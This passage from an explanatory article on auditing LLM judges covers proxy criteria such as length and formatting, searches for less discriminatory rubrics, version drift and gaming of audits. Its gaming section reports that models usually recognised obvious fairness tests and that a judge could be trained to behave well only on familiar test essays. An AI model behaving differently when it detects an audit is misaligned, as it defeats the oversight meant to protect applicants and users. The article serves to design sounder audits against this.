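Once an edit has confirmed that the judge uses a proxy, the auditor can look for a rule that serves the same purpose but relies less on that proxy. The honours programme could tell the judge to ignore length, have it score each criterion in a separate call, or have it list the distinct reasons first and score only the list. The auditor then compares the rules on agreement with the readers' argument ratings, the effect of filler, and the impact ratio. Every rule must pass the same number of essays, because a more lenient rule raises the ratio without removing the proxy.

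The law partly determines how good an alternative has to be. According to *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), some courts in employment cases have required an alternative to be "equally effective" or "equally valid", while the EEOC has suggested the looser "comparably effective". Under the EEOC's wording, a company might have to accept a slightly less accurate rule that produces a much smaller gap.

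When an auditor tries many rules and picks the one with the best result, luck tends to inflate that result. Suppose 20 prompts all have a true impact ratio of 0.70, and the auditor tests each on a different set of 1,000 essays. The best of the 20 would show a ratio of about 0.87 on average. Testing all of them on the same essays would reduce this inflation but not eliminate it. The auditor should therefore choose the rule on one set of essays and report its results on another.

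In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) prove that, as long as no two applicants are identical, some rule is perfectly accurate on one dataset and shows no disparity on another. The rule memorises the right answers for the first dataset and selects everyone in the second, so it would be useless for new applicants. They also prove that finding the least discriminatory rule is computationally intractable in general. In their experiments on real datasets, however, randomly generating alternative models sometimes reduced disparities on new data without reducing performance.

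Outsiders face a harder search than the programme's own staff. Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, note that a rejected applicant who sues may have to prove that a better model exists, with neither the money to train one nor access to the company's data. They propose training as few as seven small models, measuring the trade-off between accuracy and equal selection rates, and extrapolating to a model of the disputed size. They tested the method only on artificial data, and it still needs a sample of the company's training data. The search can be much cheaper for an LLM judge that a company controls through a prompt, because anyone with access to the same model and the essays can test a new rubric by paying only to rescore them.

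### Repeating the audit when the model changes

An audit applies only to the version of the judge that was tested. Sunkavalli recommends staying on one version where the provider allows it and rescoring the same anchor essays on a schedule. Sunkavalli also had every judge score 12 "canary" essays at the start, partway through and at the end of data collection, using a setting that suppresses randomness. A change in those scores would have shown that a provider had altered a model without changing its name.

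Anchor essays reveal a shift in severity, but a new version of the judge could keep the same average score while rewarding length twice as much. The auditor therefore also needs to repeat the edits, which takes more essays. If the effect of filler varies between essays with a standard deviation of half a point, the auditor needs about 90 pairs of original and edited essays for an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of 0.15 points. The auditor should also record unreadable replies and any default verdicts the software entered in their place. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* treats these records as part of a judge's reliability, since a new version that formats its replies differently can change the scores without judging any essay differently.

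### Judges that grade other models

The same steps work for a judge that compares chatbots, with model families or writing styles as the groups. No protected trait is involved, so the four-fifths guideline doesn't apply, and the audit checks whether the ranking measures what its makers intended. Some steps are easier because every chatbot's group is known and all the chatbots answer the same questions, so no group faces harder ones. In mathematics and programming, a program can also check whether an answer is correct without a judge.

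Suppose, in another invented example, that a judge prefers family X's answers to family Y's in 60% of pairs, while human experts prefer them in 52%. A program then removes the headings, bold text and lists from all the answers, and the judge and experts compare them again. The judge's figure falls to 55% and the experts' stays at 52%. Formatting therefore accounts for about five of the eight points by which the judge and the experts first differed. If the rubric doesn't mention formatting, then formatting is a proxy criterion. The developer may still decide that users like formatted answers and add formatting to the rubric.

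Researchers have already combined some of these steps. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) tested four judges on Arena-Hard Auto. It regressed their overall verdicts on their criterion ratings and used a language model to reformat the answers while keeping their meaning. The judges were generally fairly sensitive to formatting, but the degree varied considerably. Wedgwood and colleagues came close to a group audit when they measured GPT-5.1's preference for answers from OpenAI's models, but they didn't use edits to test what caused it. Rewriting another company's answers in the style of OpenAI's models, and vice versa, would help separate a preference for the style from a preference for the content.

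A judge that supplies training rewards needs more frequent audits, because a proxy that rarely mattered in the original answers may become common in answers produced after training. The auditor should sample new answers after each round of training instead of reusing the old set.

### Missing labels, missing factors and gaming

Organisations often don't know which group each applicant belongs to. Even the large collection that Kunievsky and Pertusi used had information on federal assistance for only about 80% of its 25,996 essays, and students without a label may differ from the rest. Inferring labels from the text is risky because a gap between inferred groups would partly reflect which writers are easy for the model to classify. In *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025), a language model guessed whether each writer was a native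 English speaker. On four of the essay sets, its scoring errors were smaller for writers whose language background it had guessed correctly. Only the group comparison and the decomposition need labels, so the filler test would have exposed the length proxy without them.

No list of factors is complete. Even a small unexplained gap offers little reassurance, because two missing factors that contribute +0.20 and −0.14 would also leave 0.06. Automated searches like those of Wedgwood and colleagues can add possible factors to the list. Adding more judges is less useful, because they may share hidden influences. *CARE* (2026) shows mathematically that if they do, a method that assumes their scores have only quality in common will combine them into a biased score.

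People can also exploit a published audit. Applicants who learn that filler raises scores by 0.15 points per 100 words will add it, which is a reason to fix the judge before publishing the result. A company can also test many models or prompts and report only the most favourable comparison, which Laufer and colleagues discuss as "D-hacking". A developer could also train a judge to behave well on a familiar set of test essays. Vohra and Ravikiran found that their models usually recognised an obvious fairness test. They warn against using their questions about a test's purpose to train models to tell audits from real use.

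An outside auditor can make gaming harder by keeping the next round's essays and edits secret and mixing them with ordinary work, while still publishing the method, sample sizes and results. The auditor can plant disparities of known size, as Vohra and Ravikiran did, to check whether the disguised test can detect them. Nobody else can check a result without the essays behind it, but releasing each set after its last use would let others verify the audit without giving the developer advance notice of the next one.
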